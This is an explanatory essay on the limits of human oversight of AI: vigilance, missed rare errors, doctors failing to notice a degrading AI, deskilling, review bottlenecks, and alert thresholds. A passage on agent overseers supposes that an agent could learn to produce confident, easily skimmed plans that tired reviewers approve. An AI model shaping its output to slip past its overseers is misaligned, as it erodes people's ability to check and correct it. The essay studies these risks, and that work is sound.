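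Her paper argues from other people's studies, and not all of it applies to AI. A reviewer reading a language model's report doesn't need fine manual timing and can usually take a few more minutes. But the reviewer still needs to know the subject, and may get less practice in it than before.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

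People miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like. This happens even though a target that stays in place, as in a scan or a contract, should be easier to catch than a signal in a vigilance task, which may come and go while the person's attention lapses. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how people search for rare targets, using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

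Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw showed cancer.

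| | Normal work (about 1% cancers) | Test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms among healthy cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers is too large for that. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in their normal work, all six readers found seven in the test session. The two settings also differed in that the readers in the session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything, because no patient depended on the result.

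When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner. This is often sensible, because most ambiguous signs are then harmless. But it suggests that a reviewer will miss a larger share of an AI's errors when the AI makes fewer of them.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses in their laboratory searches were hasty responses by people who knew that a target had been there, and that these misses were easy to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes, including slowing responses and having two people search together, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. These bursts also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, from January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn.

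An AI's overall error rate can understate how hard its errors are to notice, because each kind of error is rarer still. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases and makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, a reviewer sees each kind in only 0.1% of cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

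### What a reviewer can learn from a system that is 99% reliable

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an AI that is right 99% of the time, so ten are wrong. If she misses 30% of the errors, as the radiologists did with cancers, she catches seven and lets three through. She won't learn about those three unless somebody complains later.

Her colleague approves 1,000 similar outputs without reading them and lets all ten errors through. She is right about 99.7% of the outputs she approves, and he is right about 99.0%. If their manager rechecks 100 of the outputs he approved, the chance of finding no errors is 37%, compared with 74% for 100 of hers. The manager could therefore easily mistake the careless reviewer for the careful one. The manager could measure how much reviewers miss by planting known errors, much as Evans and colleagues planted cancers.

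A decline in the AI's accuracy is also hard to notice. If accuracy drops from 99% to 95%, the AI makes five times as many errors. But a reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day and catches 70% of the errors would still find none on 49% of days, compared with 87% before the drop. She would probably need a week or more to be confident that something had changed, and longer if she began to trust the AI more and check less.

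### Doctors with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice a much steeper decline. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recorded heart sounds, half of which were abnormal, as normal or abnormal. An AI recommended an answer for every recording. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but they edited its recommendations so that they became less accurate with every block of ten recordings.

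Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. These first answers are the study's only measure of how well people did unaided.

In the first block, participants with the AI were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. By the last block, when the AI was always wrong, they were right only 58% of the time. They did better than the AI in the second, third and fourth blocks, so they must have rejected some of its errors, but they did worse than people's unaided first answers. The combined system therefore did not achieve synergy in any of the four blocks. The accuracy of the first answers did not change significantly, so the recordings had probably not become harder.

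After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed it getting worse.

The early decline would have been hard for anyone to detect. The last column below shows how often the AI would contradict a hypothetical listener who is right 75% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's.

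| Block | AI right | AI's errors | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 7.5 |

A rise from three disagreements to four or five could easily be chance. Someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate also has good reason to blame themselves for each disagreement. If the listener is right 75% of the time, the odds are 8 to 1 that the AI is the one that's right. But seven or eight disagreements in ten recordings are very hard to reconcile with a 96% accurate AI. The procedure Schlicker and colleagues describe included no feedback on whether an answer was right, so participants could judge the AI only by these disagreements.

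In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, little better than chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, that judging first would help people resist the AI's errors. Each group had only 24 people, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is still striking, because those who judged first had often reached the right answer on their own in that block. The AI contradicted every one of those right answers, and they gave some of them up.

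Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell from block to block, although those answers did not become less accurate. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though by the end the AI was wrong every time. The researchers reached this explanation by exploring the data afterwards and call it tentative.

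Nearly half of the experiment's participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had only a recording, its visual display and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor at the bedside could examine the patient or order another test. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue might explain some of the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each recording's sound with a different recording's display, as an extra sign that the system was broken. This may have confused participants as well as warned them, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the wrong recommendations. However, a real system might deteriorate more slowly, which would be harder to notice.

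### Does using AI erode skill?

Until recently, few studies in medicine had directly tested Bainbridge's worry about lost practice. The best known is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. After that, the clinics used the AI on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

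The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI's introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall reflects their use of AI, it also makes it harder to measure how much AI helps. AI seems to add about three points to the rate the same doctors achieved on days without it. Their rate with AI was still about three points lower than in their earlier work, though that difference could be due to chance.

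The lower rate on days with AI could also have another cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the heavier workload might have left doctors more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

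Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But no statistical adjustment can fully correct for a change in workload that affected every clinic at the same time. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, so the study doesn't show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, offer a more benign reading that they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort on watching for them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining to the camera. In their view, this becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

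A larger study has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
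|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. However, the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had gained more than a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

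The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work without AI again. Even a temporary loss would matter for a reviewer whose AI fails without warning, because that reviewer has had no time to readjust.

People who learn a skill with AI from the start might be at greater risk, since they may never master it without help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found instead that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study looked back at only six doctors. Evidence from other fields of medicine is even thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning,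 found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Overseers of AI agents

A reviewer checking an AI agent has to follow a long series of actions, not just check one answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work wears down the abilities it depends on.

Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while also approving its actions, checking its results and anticipating possible harm. According to Mitchell and colleagues, users get tired and start to approve requests they have barely read. They also lose practice in the underlying task and get worse at spotting errors. If developers then treat these approvals as a sign of success when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve, which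 weakens oversight further.

There is good evidence that people overlook many faults in automated systems, including from the doctors listening to heart sounds and Skitka's students with their monitoring aid. But these people were checking single recommendations or alerts. For evidence about agents, Mitchell and colleagues draw on *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Passi co-wrote. The developers it studied treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An exploratory, qualitative study like this can reveal such habits but can't measure how many errors they let through.

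The evidence that oversight does lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, users' reports of their own declining attention, and a 2025 experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is a poor measure of whether someone can later catch an agent's mistakes. These studies also don't separate fatigue from loss of skill, so we can't tell from them whether a person who misses errors after two hours of checking only needs a break or has forgotten how to do the task and needs practice.

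Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. They have evidence for parts of it, such as experiments in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, but they don't report a case in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent worse.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but people who supervise an agent every day might also learn where it tends to go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe no experiment that tests this directly. Researchers could assign some professionals to oversee an agent for several months and others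 to do the same work by hand, then ask both groups to find the same planted errors.

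## When does checking the AI's work cost more than the AI saves?

A reviewer who catches every planted error may still take so long that the work would have gone faster without the AI. Delegating a job to an AI saves time only if

instructing time + checking time + (chance of failure × repair time) < time to do the job oneself

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes and instructing the AI takes 5. When the AI fails, the person has to do the whole job, which takes another 60 minutes. The AI then has to succeed more than 42% of the time to be worth using if checking its work takes 20 minutes, and more than 83% of the time if checking takes 45.

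| Checking time | Repair time | Success rate needed | Speed-up if the AI never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | None (always saves time) | 2.4 times |
| 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 42% | 2.4 times |
| 20 minutes | 90 minutes | 61% | 2.4 times |
| 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 83% | 1.2 times |

Repairing a faulty draft can take longer than the original job if the person has to untangle it first. The condition also holds only if the check finds every failure. Faults that an inattentive reviewer misses cause further losses later.

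OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), which compares AI models' work with that of human professionals, uses almost the same formula but leaves out instructing time. On a subset of its tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do the work, and a review took 109 minutes. GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred it to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one draft and redoes the task whenever the draft isn't better, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it this way is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough raises the speedup to 1.39 times.

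*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that these speed-ups depend heavily on the assumption that a failed draft is worthless. If the expert could fix every failed draft instantly, the work would go 3.56 times as fast. Even a perfect, instant model could not make it more than about 3.7 times as fast unless reviewing also got faster. Newer models fail less often than GPT-5, which is from 2025. At an 80% success rate, one try per task would make the work about 2.1 times as fast.

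The person who saves time by using AI is often not the one who has to check its work. If a developer saves 40 minutes by letting an AI write some code, but three colleagues each need 15 minutes longer to review it, the team loses five minutes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises several studies of this problem in open-source software, where anyone can propose changes and the maintainers, often volunteers, have to examine them. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) write that low-quality AI-generated reports had taken up much of the maintainers' attention and revealed few real problems.

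### Developers who took longer with AI

In METR's 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. The 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

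People who know a project this well can do many tasks quickly themselves, so an AI saves them time only if they can instruct it and check its work even faster. This could explain the slowdown, but the total times don't show how much of the extra time went into checking.

The trial is weak evidence about today's tools. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with newer tools (METR, 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

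METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore lacked many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

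Developers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Part of the gap may arise because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. METR also warns that such estimates can be too high, as they were in its 2025 trial.

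### Review as a queue

The break-even condition treats each job separately, but a reviewer's jobs compete for the same hours. Suppose one reviewer can clear ten items a day on average. If items arrive at random and the time each review takes also varies randomly (with an exponential distribution), then

average days in the system = 1 ÷ (items the reviewer can clear per day − items arriving per day)

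The time in the system includes both the wait and the review itself.

| Arrivals per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.8 | 98% | 5 days | 49 |
| 12 | 100% | Grows without end | Grows by about 2 a day |

Delays become long even before arrivals exceed the reviewer's capacity. If an AI raises a team's output from five items a day to nine, each item takes five times as long to get through review. If output then rises another 9%, to 9.8 items a day, each item takes five times as long again. This happens because the reviewer can't use an idle hour on a quiet day to check work that arrives tomorrow, and at 9.8 items a day there is almost no spare time to work through a sudden batch.

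Faulty work adds to the reviewer's queue because it must be checked again after repair. If the reviewer returns 30% of everything they check, seven new items a day require ten checks a day.

When more work arrives than people can check, they can let it wait or spend less time on each item. A reviewer who clears ten items in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each. If 12 items arrive each day and the reviewer wants to keep the average turnaround at one day, they need to be able to clear 13 a day, which leaves 37 minutes for each. Spending less time is tempting because colleagues notice a delay immediately but may not notice a missed fault for months, if ever.

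### A company that doubled its output

One software company's records show delays and lighter checking. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

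| | Before the rise | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the company did not choose at random who used AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so the researchers can't tell from the data whether AI caused it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

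The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with written human comments fell by almost half, though the number with such comments rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each reviewer's capacity for detailed review hardly changed, and that most of the extra work got a silent approval or no human review. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems.

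Work that received detailed review also became slower to merge. Among pull requests with written human comments, the slowest tenth originally took at least about 63 hours from first commit (a saved change to the code) to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again only because more pull requests bypassed this kind of review.

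Lighter checking did not lead to more reversions, in which developers undo a change after merging it. Reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If detailed human review had been catching many serious faults, reversions should have risen, unless the AI reviewers caught those faults instead. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and can't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

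The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, including unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. By April 2026, it was spending an average of $856 per developer per month on one tool, Claude Code, up from $42 in July 2025. Its managers would have to add that spending to the cost of checking.

In open-source AI projects, the heaviest users of agents account for much of the drop in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among developers who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%.

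Maintainers often merge AI agents' pull requests without any outside comment or review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines two large datasets in which this happened with 79% and 49% of agents' pull requests. Some of these probably belong to one-person projects, where there was nobody else to review them.

### More code, but few more releases

Outside this one company, AI has also increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matching each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

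| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of AI tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Commits rose by 180% with all three, but releases rose by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, with 0 meaning not at all. Suppose a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort. At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the code alone would raise the stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by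 only 26%.

The explanation fits the pattern, but the data don't show how much of the bottleneck is review. Developers may also put more changes into each release. More software isn't necessarily more useful, either. The number of new apps rose in several of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

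### Security flaws found faster than people can fix them

Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for security flaws and lists the results in a public ledger. By 2 November, the ledger held 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Maintainers then have to understand each reported flaw and write a patch. The May figures below come from a post on the security site Openwall (2026).

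| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each day between these dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports and patched about three flaws. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so that they had time to design patches.

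Some of the backlog may not be worth fixing. The 94% includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without the security firms checking them first. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered several totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates of its own.

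*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws that high. This makes it harder for maintainers to decide what to fix first. Garrity also found that 18 flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them, so the time spent on those reports gained little. Anthropic's summary page listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202.

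The search may still have been worthwhile despite the backlog, since attackers might otherwise have found some of these flaws first. But a flaw stays dangerous until maintainers patch it, so finding more adds little protection while they are still working through earlier reports.

### Scientific peer review

Scientific journals face the same problem, because AI makes papers easier to write but editors and reviewers still have to read them. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,957 submissions to Organization Science, a journal its authors help edit. Submissions were 42% higher in 2024 and 2025 than in the two years before. Papers that a detection program flagged as heavily AI-written accounted for nearly all the rise.

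The journal rejects most of these papers, many at the first screening, but an editor still has to look at each one. Gartenberg and colleagues say that editors have protected the review process so far, "but the humans are getting tired."

Organisers can recruit more reviewers, at least for a while. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, twice as many as the year before. The conference nearly tripled its committee to over 28,000 people, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. They warn that such growth brings in less experienced reviewers.

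*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the number of willing reviewers can shrink. Once research becomes easy enough to produce, reviewer capacity and the amount of verified knowledge stop growing and may fall, even if editors make the best possible decisions. If reviewers withdraw, the loss can get worse.

### AI as the reviewer

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In a pilot for the AAAI conference, an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 each. Survey participants rated its reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But the AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers, so the pilot did not test whether the conference could manage with fewer. Committee members had another review to read, and only 13.8% of those who responded said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

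On GitHub, an AI reviewer seems to have increased maintainers' work. Xu and colleagues compared 689 maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer in 2025 with others who had not yet started. Those with the AI reviewer then handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. The researchers suggest that quick feedback encourages people to contribute more. But maintainers may also have started using the AI reviewer because their projects were getting busier.

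AI-reviewed pull requests from humans were merged slightly faster than pull requests without an AI review, while AI-reviewed ones from bots (mostly simple automated programs) took longer. But the comparison group included both human and bot pull requests, so the difference may partly reflect how maintainers treat bots in general.

Faster reviews can lengthen the queue if they attract enough extra work. Suppose a maintainer can clear ten items a day and receives nine, so that each is finished a day after it arrives, on average. An AI reviewer raises the maintainer's capacity to 10.5 items a day, but arrivals rise by 10% to 9.9. The average time from arrival to completion then increases to about 1.7 days.

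*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of code, although developers said that it helped with quality and speed. Teams that were already overloaded may have been the first to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

An AI reviewer's comments also take time to read. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions, a much lower rate than for human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions increased the code's length and complexity more than the adopted human ones did.

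AI review therefore also saves time only if enough of the work it checks is faulty. In an experiment in *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), an AI reviewer screened code changes before automated tests. It added 5.6 seconds for each sound change and saved 8.8 seconds for each faulty one, so it saved time only if more than 39% of the changes were faulty. The threshold is lower when the AI saves people's time. If a maintainer needs two minutes to read the AI's comments on a sound change but saves 30 minutes on each faulty one, AI review saves time once about 6% of changes are faulty.

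An AI reviewer may be less useful for code that another AI wrote. Shi and colleagues, in their research on overseeing AI, found that two language models' errors coincided more often than a person's and a model's did. If the same is true of code, an AI reviewer would tend to miss the faults that an AI author makes. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced part of its human review with AI review, and reversions did not increase, but faults that both AIs missed might not have led to a reversion yet.

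## When is an assistant too cautious, and when too confident?

Whoever sets up an AI reviewer must choose how likely a fault has to be before the AI comments on it. Lowering this threshold helps the AI catch more faults but also makes it interrupt people more often about sound work. The same choice comes up when an AI warns doctors about patients, refuses dangerous requests, answers questions it may get wrong, or asks permission before it acts. An assistant is too cautious or too confident when its threshold doesn't match how much harm each kind of error does.

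### One threshold, two kinds of error

Signal detection theory describes a warning system with two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of real problems that set off the alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 9 of its 108 alerts, or about 8%, are correct, although it classifies 90% of all patients correctly.

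Such a system usually gives each patient a risk score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Researchers measure how well the scores separate ill patients from healthy ones with a quantity called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Here d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. Moving the threshold leaves d′ unchanged but makes one type of error more common and the other less common. The table shows the same system at four thresholds, assuming that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width.

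| Sensitivity | Ill patients flagged (of 10) | Healthy patients flagged (of 990) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.9 | 402 | 2% |
| 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 70% | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 49% |

The best setting depends on what each error costs. An alert is worthwhile if

chance of illness > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing an illness is as bad as 50 false alarms, the system should raise an alert whenever the chance of illness is above about 2%. It can therefore be wrong in 98% of its alerts without being too cautious. At this ratio, the setting with 90% sensitivity does the least total harm of the four. If a miss is only as bad as 10 false alarms, 70% sensitivity is better, and if it is as bad as 1,000, 99% is better.

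Only scores that better separate ill patients from healthy ones can reduce both missed cases and false alarms at once. A system with a d′ of 3.5 could flag the same nine ill patients with about 13 false alarms instead of 99.

Having a person check every alert works much like raising the threshold, because the team then acts only when both the system and the person flag a problem. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they look at. When they have time to review only a small part of the alerts, the team acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, the false alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the team acts on only 88.5% of attacks.

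### Alerts that people learn to ignore

These calculations assume that people respond to an alert the same way however many they get. If doctors ignore a larger share of alerts when they get more of them, a less sensitive alarm can lead them to find more illness. Suppose doctors using the system with 90% sensitivity investigate only half of its 108 alerts, and can't tell which are real. On average, they will find 4.5 of the 10 ill patients. If they investigated all of the 28 or so alerts at the 70% setting, they would find seven.

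Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is obeying an alarm when it sounds, from reliance, which is trusting it when it is silent. In his account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. In the example with 90% sensitivity, 8% of alerts are correct, compared with 99.9% of silences, so a doctor has good reason to doubt the alerts and still trust the silence. Skitka's students trusted their monitoring aid's silence too much and overlooked events it had missed.

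Hospitals have long experience with this problem. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. A systematic review, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, describes two university hospitals where doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts (93%). At two other large medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* reports override rates from 49% to 96% across studies.

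Doctors can have a high override rate even when they consider every alert carefully. If 8% of alerts are clinically significant, a doctor who judged each one perfectly would override 92% of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* mentions a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%.

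Doctors who get used to overriding false alerts may also override the few that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, describes how repeated false alerts can turn overriding into a habit. Researchers call this alert fatigue, but they disagree about what causes it. Doctors may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it too often, or they may have too much information to handle in too little time. If the second explanation is right, cutting other work could help as much as cutting alerts.

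The evidence that the number of alerts has a direct effect is weaker than it appears from the override rates. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, cites a study in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the nurses described their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

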